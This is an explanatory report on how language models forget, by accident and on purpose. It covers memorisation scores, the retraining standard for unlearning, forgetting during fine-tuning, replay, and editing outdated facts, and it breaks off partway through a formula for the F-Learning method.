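# Deliberate and Unintended Forgetting in Deployed Language Models: Whether to Erase Outdated Facts and Personal Data

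## What does it mean for a language model to forget?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their makers train on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web. Forgetting is the loss of something a model acquired in training, such as a fact, a skill or a person's telephone number. It can happen by accident when a developer trains the model further for an unrelated purpose. A developer can also cause it deliberately, because information is out of date or because the person it concerns wants it removed. Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, credit Cao and Yang with coining the name in 2015.

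A language model has no store of memories from which a single one could be lost, though the everyday word "forget" suggests that it does. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this.

### How training puts information into weights

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that calculates with them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the gap. Early in training, its predictions are close to random. The training program compares them with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. A weight that shifted for the sentence about turning left shifts again for a recipe and again for a court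 report, so what the model learns from one document is spread across many weights that other documents have also changed.

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses most of the text in this way and provides most of the model's knowledge of the world. Post-training then changes the same weights. Developers first train the model on example conversations (instruction tuning), then score answers it produces and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning).

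OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the data it trains them on. This must be true of the data as a whole, because the weights are far too small to hold it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of bits. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored some of them. The models' capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. The researchers mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the figure for small models also applies to this one, it can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, around a two-thousandth of the volume of its training text.

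Even a two-thousandth can include many addresses. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models that differ only in whether the training text included certain planted passages, including templated biographies copied 0 to 256 times. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). When a biography had been copied 16 times, an attacker who already had the rest of it could use this model to pick out the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker who had only the name did much worse. Specific details can therefore be recovered from the weights, though the weights are not an archive of the training text, and repetition in that text makes recovery more likely. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet.

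An engineer can delete a row from a database, but nobody can simply delete an entry from a language model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tells people who ask about their personal data that its models "do not store text like a database". It also says that it does not link personal data in its training material to particular individuals, which limits its ability to find the data about any one person. Even if it found the relevant web page and removed it from the training collection, Neel and colleagues point out that this may keep the page out of future models but does not remove its influence on existing ones. They add in a footnote that the page may still influence future models if existing models help to train them. OpenAI, for example, now uses its own models to generate some of its training material.

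### Chat logs, saved memories and search indexes

Much of what a chatbot seems to remember never enters the model's weights. The software around the model fetches stored text and adds it to the model's input before the model answers.

Past conversations are one such store. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the account view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons. Anthropic also deletes conversations from its back-end storage within 30 days, though it may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user has let it train on them. Saved memories are notes about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. They are stored separately from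 chats, so deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users to delete both. A search index is a catalogue of web pages that the chatbot can consult while it answers. OpenAI runs one crawler for its search index and another for training data, and website owners can allow one and block the other.

Each of these stores holds the information as text, which somebody can find and delete as in any filing system. Deletion becomes difficult when stored text is used as training data. According to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, a Claude user who withdraws permission for training keeps old chats out of future training runs, but runs that have already started continue to use them.

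### Deliberate, unintended and collateral forgetting

Once information is in the weights, a model can lose it in three ways, which differ in what the developer was trying to do.

Deliberate forgetting, or erasure, is any intervention meant to make a trained model lose particular information. The word covers attempts that fail.

Unintended forgetting is the loss of knowledge or ability as a side effect of further training for another purpose. For example, Wei and colleagues inserted passages into only the first quarter of pre-training in one set of 1-billion-weight models, and the finished model had not memorised them. The later training used other text and was not designed to remove the passages. When the same passages appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model reproduced more of them than a model trained on them throughout.

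Collateral forgetting is the loss of something the model should have kept, caused by an attempt to erase something else. Identifying it requires knowing what the model should have kept, and that requires a way to measure what a given piece of training data contributed.

### The memorisation score

In a hypothetical case, a town councillor's home address appears on only one web page. The same page mentions the office she holds, which hundreds of other pages also mention. A developer trains a model many times with that page in the training text and many times without it, then asks each resulting model for her address and her office.

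| Question | Correct with the page | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her home address | 80% | 1% | 79 points |
| Her office | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

The last column is the memorisation score, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced for programs that attach labels to examples. Write D for the training data, A for the training procedure, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th example with its correct answer. Then

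mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for f trained by A on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for f trained by A on D without example i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data start from different random weights and produce different models. A high score means that the model gets the example right although the answer is, in Feldman's words, "hard to predict based on the rest of the dataset". He suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. By that threshold, the councillor's address, at 0.79, is memorised and her office, at 0.01, is not, even though the model is more likely to get her office right.

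That last point can be confusing, because in ordinary speech we would say that the model had memorised the office most thoroughly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found the same pattern in real text. They adapted the score to language models by replacing "gives the right label" with the share of next tokens a model predicts correctly. For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. Training a separate pair of models for every document would have taken too much computation, and random variation between single runs would have hidden the difference. A press notice set in capitals scored 0.65, while a stock-market item from a template that recurs with only the company names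 changed scored 0.04. Among news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). By contrast, counts of how often a model reproduces a text rise with repetition. The two results are compatible because reproduction tests measure what a model can recite, while the memorisation score measures how much its performance depends on one document.

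This keeps the model from forgetting the councillor's office along with the page. But if a second website has copied her address, the model might still give the address 76% of the time after the first page alone is removed. The first page's score would then be 0.04, and removing its influence would barely help her.

Memorisation of this sort can also make a model more accurate, so better training would not necessarily remove it. Feldman proved, in a simplified model of learning, that when many kinds of example are individually rare, a program has to memorise the one-off cases to reach near-optimal accuracy, because it cannot tell from a single example whether a rare case is useful or meaningless. In a numerical illustration with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 samples, a program that does not fit the one-off cases ends up about 7 percentage points less accurate than it could be. The same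 capacity that lets a language model retain the councillor's address also helps it get facts about obscure villages and minor poets right.

### The retrained reference

The forget set, S, is the set of training examples whose effect someone wants to remove (in the example, the single page). The retain set, D ∖ S, is the rest of the training data. Researchers judge removal against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. In the example, this reference gives the address 1% of the time and the office 94% of the time, and a model from which the page's influence has gone should give them at the same rates.

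One sure way to get such a model is to retrain, at the full cost of training, every time somebody asks. Erasure methods try to reach the same place more cheaply, by starting from the finished model and adjusting it. Call such a method U. It takes the trained model A(D), the forget set and the data, and returns an altered model U(A(D), S, D). The usual formal test asks whether anyone could tell that model from a retrained one. Neel and colleagues stated it for long sequences of additions and deletions, adopting an idea of Ginart and colleagues that in turn comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how little a result may depend on any one person's data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it in a simpler form. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for any data D, any forget set S and any set R of possible models,

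Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ

For any property a model might have, the probability that retraining produces a model with that property and the probability that erasure does may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce the same distribution of models, which is called exact unlearning.

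If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Retrained models give the councillor's address 1% of the time and name her office 94% of the time. After erasure, the first figure must therefore be between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and the second between about 93.3% and 94.7%. A model that refused every question about her would score zero on both and fail the test each time.

Triantafillou and colleagues explain that erasure in this sense removes only the additional knowledge a model has because it trained on the forget set. A model can therefore still answer some questions about the forget set after a successful erasure. The effect of erasure depends on the memorisation score, which measures how much training on an example changes the model's answer to that example, and on cross-influence, which measures how much it changes the answer to another. If both are low, the right erasure changes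 nothing. If the memorisation score is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses only the forget set's content. If both are high, the model also gets worse at questions outside the forget set, as it should, because the reference model retrained without that set is worse at them too. This loss is not collateral forgetting, which includes only what the reference model has and the altered model lacks.

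The test is hard to apply to a large language model. Neel and colleagues proved their guarantees for convex models, whose training error has the shape of a single bowl, and language models are not convex. A single comparison also can't settle the question, because the definition concerns two distributions of models and each takes many runs to estimate. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept that retraining a leading model is often infeasible. They recommend using the best available stand-in, such as a version of the model saved before the disputed data was added, and stating plainly what it fails to capture.

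### What the word "unlearning" should mean

All of this assumes that the thing to remove is a definite set of examples. In much of the work published as unlearning, researchers have instead tried to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons, an artist's style, or everything to do with Harry Potter. They usually have some examples of what they want to remove, but they want the model to lose all of it, including what it learned from pages nobody has listed.

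In April 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed a name for each of the two aims. *Untraining* undoes the effect of training on the forget set, and is judged against the retrained reference described above. *Unlearning*, in their usage, removes the entire concept or behaviour that the forget set illustrates. It is judged against a model retrained without any example of the concept, A(D ∖ S_full), where S_full contains every example of it in the training data. In the councillor's case, untraining would remove the influence of one page, while unlearning her address would also remove the influence of the second website and of any page from which the address could be worked out.

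Confusing the two causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which methods that worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed badly when it held only some. The same confusion can make test results misleading. A common test checks whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was in the training data. A model might pass it and still retain detailed knowledge of the dangerous subject from other sources.

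Yoon and colleagues (June 2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified set of data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without it. They would give everything else other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal. They argue that a request to forget a subject has no fixed boundary. "Forget Stephen King" might cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. Someone has to decide what to include, and that decision is a policy about what the model should say. They also object that using the term loosely lets researchers accept weak evidence. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, compares each altered model with a retrained one, but several later papers used TOFU without that comparison and counted it a success when the model stopped giving the reference answers. A model can stop giving those answers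 while its weights still encode them.

Their hardest case concerns skills. A developer might train a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model might get better at mathematics in general. It would pass many tests of forgetting if it refused to reproduce those solutions. Under the retraining standard, it must also lose any mathematical ability it gained from them, however much its users would miss it.

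There is a reasonable case for using "unlearning" broadly, and Yoon and colleagues make much of it themselves. Most people fear exposure. The councillor wants to keep strangers from learning where she lives, and doesn't care how closely the model resembles one trained without the deleted data. If the second website keeps her address in the retain set, even a perfectly retrained model will go on giving it out. Methods aimed at behaviour often don't need access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. A retrained model may also give a plausible but false answer, which could be worse for her than a refusal. Finally, hundreds of researchers already use the word broadly, so it could remain an umbrella term, with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier commits an author to a particular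 standard of evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues like it less, because "data unlearning" could describe either the method's input or its result.

The critics are right that a claim to have removed data needs to be checked against a model retrained without that data, or a fair substitute, and that a model's failure to output the data is not enough. But the two proposals use conflicting terms. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call "machine unlearning", and they use "unlearning" for an aim that Yoon and colleagues would not allow to be called that. Adopting either set of terms would mislead anyone who had learned the other.

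From here on, this report uses "machine unlearning" broadly, for the field and its family of methods, and uses narrower terms where the distinctions matter. Removal of training influence means making a model match the retrained reference. Concept removal means taking out a whole fact, subject or ability, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set. Suppression means that a model stops stating something its weights still encode. Knowledge editing means changing the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. Erasure, or deliberate forgetting, means any attempt, by any method, to make a model lose particular information, whether or not it succeeds.

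## How much do models forget without anyone intending it?

After pre-training a model, developers usually teach it to follow instructions, then perhaps to reason or write code, and a customer may train it again on legal or medical text. Any of these rounds can make the model forget some of what it learned earlier. In widely used models, the loss on standard tests is usually modest, about 8 questions in every hundred, and gains elsewhere often offset it. Training on narrow material can do far more damage, although some of it is reversible.

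### Why new training damages old knowledge

The training program measures error only on the current training text. If that text is a set of legal documents, the program changes whichever weights reduce the error on legal documents. The calculation does not account for the fact that the same weights also helped the model name the capital of Chad.

A simplified memory shows how the damage spreads. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, represent the subject of each fact by a list of numbers, its key k. A grid of weights W turns the key into an internal state, h = Wk, from which the model reads the answer. A training step on a new fact b changes W so as to correct the error δ_b in that fact's state. The state of an old fact a then moves too:

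Δh_a = −η (k_b · k_a) δ_b

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and k_b · k_a measures how much the two keys overlap. For keys of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. With an overlap of 0.3, the old fact's state moves 30% as far as the new fact's, in a direction that suits only the new fact. One such shift may not change the old answer, but thousands in the same direction can.

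Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and then do a second kind of addition. As it learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in the small neural networks of 1989, calling it "catastrophic interference".

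### Counting losses question by question

An average test score can hide forgetting. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others scores the same as before, even though users who need the lost answers can no longer get them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore asked each model the same questions before and after training. They counted answers that went from right to wrong as forgetting and those that went from wrong to right as gains.

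Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so some "forgotten" answers were only lucky guesses that failed the second time. The researchers estimate this share as

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is the model's accuracy and k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no answer improves. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Before training, the model got 20% wrong. A guess among four options misses three times for every time it hits, so a further 6.7% were probably right by luck. At the later error rate of 30%, 2 points' worth of these would turn wrong by chance, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. (The paper gives about 6 for this example, but its formula yields 8.)

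The correction is rough. A question the model only guessed at is more likely than average to be answered wrong next time, so subtracting 2 points may be too little. But a model that has barely changed will often make the same guess twice, and then 2 points is too much.

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

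| Training stage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pre-training on mathematics (one model) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

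The 21.4% loss comes from one mathematics model that often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random multilingual text. The other models in that row lost less than 10%. Larger models generally forgot less.

Losses varied by subject. After instruction tuning, models began to fail 4 to 9% of the mathematics questions and began to answer another 14 to 22% correctly. They began to fail 12 to 25% of the questions in the category called "culture" and 7 to 23% in "knowledge". These labels are loose, since "culture" consists of only two tasks, one on sport and one on recommending films, and "knowledge" combines general-knowledge questions with counting objects and understanding short stories. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about rare facts, such as an address that appears on a single web page.

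### Why other studies find heavier losses

Harmon and colleagues list many earlier studies that report heavy forgetting, including one in which scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about 10 points. Researchers who run such studies typically train a model on one narrow task after another, while companies that release models usually mix many kinds of training material.

The largest losses in Harmon and colleagues' own collection also followed narrow training. Of two 7-billion-weight models built on the same instruction-tuned model, the one trained to reason about code lost 17.7% and the one trained on a broader mixture lost 8.4%. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because the code model sometimes put its answer inside a Python program, where the scoring software could miss it.

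Results also depend on which abilities researchers test. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general capabilities, including instruction following and multilingual understanding. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training a 14-billion-weight model on reasoning examples raised its score on a harder version of MMLU from 61.8% to 69.3%, but its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

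The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that several studies of forgetting used one fixed training recipe, or chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task without accounting for what the model loses. A smaller learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but in *Rethinking Generalization* one five times smaller left the instruction-following score even lower, at 40.5%.

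### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually from people or another model, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself. Harmon and colleagues report the two together because they saw similar forgetting from both. Their closest comparison is between two 32-billion-weight models built on the same base. QwQ, trained with reinforcement learning, lost 5.4%, while a model trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek's R1 lost 6.0%.

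In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a model with 3 billion weights by each method, with dozens of settings, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Among models that reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

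Their explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the model's answers less. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

A model might always solve a sum correctly, using one style 90% of the time and another 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both styles, so it need not change the proportions, and the divergence can stay at zero. If a teacher's examples all use the second style, supervised fine-tuning might reverse the proportions. The divergence would then be about 1.76, although the model would be no better at sums.

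In a small image-recognition experiment, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions.

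Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, in models of up to 8 billion weights. They attribute this to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples before each pass through the data, but examples written once by the original model were not enough. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting. In a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one, the best fit to new examples alone gives the old behaviour a probability of zero.

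It is less certain that KL explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning than that the difference exists. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier task even though it changed the model's outputs more than supervised fine-tuning did. Forgetting also depends on the source of the training examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma both learned from the same large Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model forgot much less than Gemma, whose own answers were less like the teacher's.

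These results can be reconciled with Harmon and colleagues' finding. Harmon and colleagues compared finished products whose developers had used different data and different amounts of training, which could easily mask the effect of the method. Shenfeld and colleagues isolated that effect, but in a small model that learned one task at a time, and they leave open whether the advantage persists in the largest models.

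### Losses other than facts

Most of these tests measure only whether a model still answers correctly. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) also measured how it behaves. They trained seven models of up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on factual questions and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

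Instruction tuning did the most harm. In Meta's Llama models, it reduced multilingual performance by up to 29.4% and consistency over several turns of conversation by 16.6%. Gemma models became 54.9% less willing to attempt tasks with missing information, and their answers became much shorter. Under matched conditions, instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average, while direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered them by 2.7%. Unlike Harmon and colleagues, the CapTrack researchers found no consistent benefit from larger model size.

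Some of these changes are not losses of knowledge or ability. A law firm may prefer shorter answers, and it can be sensible to decline a task that lacks essential information. The multilingual losses are harder to excuse, and a developer who checked only factual scores would have missed them.

### Knowledge that is still there

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the knowledge to answer it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts about fictitious people. Zheng, Cai and colleagues taught a model about 100,000 of these people and trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

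The researchers next retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Even when the model had finished training on the new people, this retraining brought accuracy on the other half back to 96%. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so they must still have been stored in the weights. The model had lost mainly the ability to use its knowledge to answer the questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

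Palit and colleagues explain how this can happen. When many new facts push the model towards the same group of answers, the internal states of all the old facts shift together. The model then favours the new answers, but the old facts' states keep their relative positions, so the information that distinguishes them survives. As the model learns the new facts individually, the common shift starts to hinder that learning, and further training can reverse it. In one experiment, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned without the model seeing them again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulated and caused a slower, lasting loss.

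They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. Recall recovered by itself when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details, but not when they were about real products. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the common shift stayed useful. In both cases, they restored most of the old facts by subtracting the strongest direction from each weight update. Subtracting a random direction of the same size did not have this effect.

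Some of the forgetting in the benchmark studies may be of this kind, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. Routine updates are also not a reliable way to remove private information, because an updated model may stop giving the councillor's address and then start again after more training on something else. Separate experiments test whether knowledge erased on purpose can return in the same way.

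### Replay and limits on weight change

Replay means mixing some of the old training text into the new. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They report that a mixture with just 1% of pre-training text prevents forgetting, which they measure as the rise in prediction error on the original kind of text. Their fitted formula suggests a large reduction, though not complete prevention:

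rise in error = A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of new tokens and p is the share of replayed text. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each kind of material. Replay has the same effect in the formula as adding weights. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay has the effect of making the model 6.4 times larger, which cuts the first term to about a quarter.

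Outsiders rarely have a model's original training text, so Marek and colleagues had models generate a substitute and penalised any change in their predictions on it during further training. When they taught a small Llama model a language for designing computer chips, this almost eliminated the losses on general-knowledge and science tests. The method worked less well for models with little spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

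Zheng and colleagues compared several remedies on their fictitious people. In every row below, the model answered more than 99% of questions about the new people correctly.

| Remedy | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% |
| Replay of text the model generated | 18.9% |
| Freezing the lowest layers | 44.2% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
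| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

Self-generated replay did badly here because many of the details the model generated were false. Marek and colleagues' tests covered widely known subjects, which a model can reproduce more reliably than a little-known person's birthday. The method may therefore protect general ability better than it protects rare facts.

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that seem most important to the old task, but it barely helped in this test. Keeping the weights fixed in the lowest layers, which process the input first, worked better. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps all the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Thede and colleagues found that tighter limits of this kind reduced forgetting but also reduced what the model learned about law. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned less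 and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of the old and new models did not reliably help in Harmon and colleagues' tests. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the distance the weights move poorly predicts how much a model forgets.

A developer who knows how a model will be used can also include some of the specialist text in pre-training. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models trained this way needed less adjustment later and forgot less general knowledge.

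Replay, which mixes old text such as web pages into each new round of training, protects whatever that text contains from being forgotten. This includes outdated facts and home addresses, unless someone has removed the pages containing them first.

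## Should a model forget facts that are out of date?

Jeff Bezos was Amazon's chief executive in 2019, and Andy Jassy succeeded him in 2021. If a model's training data covers both periods, it includes both names with that title. A user might ask the model "Who is Amazon's chief executive?" or "Who was Amazon's chief executive in 2019?" If the model answers "Jeff Bezos" to both, only the second answer is correct. Removing his name from the model might correct the first answer, but it would make the second one wrong.

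For most outdated facts, a model should ideally give the newer answer by default and the older one when the question asks about an earlier date. Current methods of editing weights achieve this only some of the time. Giving the model a document to consult has worked better in most tests, provided the document is up to date.

### For and against erasing the old answer

One argument for erasure is that outdated text accumulates in training data. When an office changes hands, the web already holds years of text naming the previous holder and very little naming the new one. Later training may add the new name without displacing the old one, so the model could give either when asked. The user sees a fluent answer with no sign of its age, which matters more if the question is about a withdrawn drug than about a football coach. If the fact concerns an identifiable person, data protection law may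 also require it to be accurate.

The case against forgetting is that "Jeff Bezos ran Amazon in 2019" is still true, even though "Jeff Bezos runs Amazon" no longer is. *History Matters* (2023) represents each fact by five items, (s, r, o, t_s, t_u): a subject, a relation, an object, and the relation's start and end dates. A correct update gives the old fact an end date and adds the new fact beside it. Historians need the old entry, as do lawyers working out which tax rule applied to a sale in 2019 and engineers maintaining programs written for an old version of a software library.

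These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first concerns the answer a model gives by default, and the second concerns what it can still give when asked. Erasure is necessary only if the default cannot change while the old fact stays. (Errors are a different matter. If a newspaper printed the wrong date of birth, a model loses almost nothing by forgetting it.)

### Two answers in the same weights

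A model that names the previous office holder may never have learned the new name, or it may have learned both and favour the older one. Erasing the old name could conceivably help in the second case, but in the first it would leave the model with no answer.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They took 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The office holders were heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four open base models (models without instruction tuning) with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. For each change, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new names, first after an undated question and then after a dated one such as "As of 2023, who was the head of state of ...?"

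They counted a conflict when the model assigned a higher probability to the older name without a date and to the newer name with one. They excluded changes where the newer name remained very improbable even with a date, since the model might not have learned it. Among the rest, the conflict rate ranged from 4.1% in the smallest model to 10.3% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Heads of state had the highest rate in every model, up to 23.5%.

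The researchers then put only a date in front of the undated question. This made the newer name the more probable one in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. The date does not contain the name, so the name must have come from the weights. The result partly follows from how a conflict is defined, since some dated question must already bring out the newer name, so it mainly shows that the effect persists when the wording changes.

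Experiments on the models' internal states support the same conclusion. The researchers copied the internal state at the last word of the dated question, one layer at a time, into the model's processing of the undated question. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72 to 85% of cases. They also shifted the internal state in the average direction that a date moves it, which switched 29 to 62% of answers, while shifts of equal size in a random direction switched 18 to 31%. None of these interventions changed the weights, so where the answer switched, the model already had both facts available and gave the wrong one by default. The frequent switches after random shifts suggest that the two answers had similar probabilities in many cases.

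The date mattered more than an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact, which recovered the newer name in only 15 to 42% of conflicts.

Conflict explains only a minority of the outdated answers, however. Over all 8,746 changes, each model favoured the older name about 53 or 54% of the time, close to what guessing would produce. For Llama, that is roughly 4,700 changes, of which about one in eight (596) met the definition of a conflict. In many of the others, the model may have learned neither name, or only the old one. These results also come from scoring a choice between two given names. When the models wrote freely, they often drifted into definitions, and no technique reliably produced the newer name. Because the sample is drawn from office changes, not users' questions, the rates do not show how often users encounter the problem.

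The researchers also could not reliably detect conflicts automatically. They trained a detector on the models' internal states, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its working threshold, it caught 3 to 23% of the conflicts. A developer who wanted to erase only the harmful old answers would therefore have no dependable way to find them without already knowing the correct answers. Putting a date in front of every question avoids that problem, and in the experiment it left 93 to 98% of the models' choices on non-conflicting changes as they were.

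### How an editor rewrites a fact

Knowledge editing changes the default by altering the model's weights. Two of the best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-step procedure these methods share.

The first step is to locate the layers that supply the fact. An engineer runs the model on a question it answers correctly and records every internal state. A second run adds random noise to the words that name the subject, which spoils the answer. Further runs keep the noise but restore one recorded state at a time. The effect of each state is

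IE = P(correct answer, state restored) − P(correct answer, noise only)

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Huang and colleagues found that restoring a single component had the largest effect in an early layer, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring it raised the probability of the right answer by 0.549 on average.

The second step is to compute a new value for that state. Call the present value v₀. With the weights fixed, the editor searches for an adjustment δ that makes the new answer probable:

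δ* = the δ that minimises −log P(new answer | question, state v₀ + δ) + Ω(δ)

The term Ω penalises adjustments that disturb other things. The target is v* = v₀ + δ*.

The third step is to change the weights so that the model produces v* by itself. In the simplified memory described earlier, a grid of weights W turns a subject's key k into a state Wk. The simplest change that gives the required result is

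W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, but the edit also changes the states of other subjects whose keys overlap with k, as ordinary training does. ROME makes a more careful change of this type in a single layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once.

An edit of this kind that corrects the present-tense answer tends to change the answer for 2019 as well. Huang and colleagues compared the internal state at the subject's name when the question gave a new date and when it gave an old one. In the layers that editors change, the two states were almost identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). The editor therefore cannot store "Jassy" under one date and "Bezos" under another at that point.

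### Does it help to erase the old answer first?

If the old answer gets in the way of the new one, removing it beforehand might make room. This is the idea behind F-Learning, the method of *Forgetting before Learning* (2023). It first trains a copy of the model on the old facts, to find out which way the weights move when the model learns them. It then moves the original weights θ the opposite way:

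θ′ = θ − λ(θ_old − θ)

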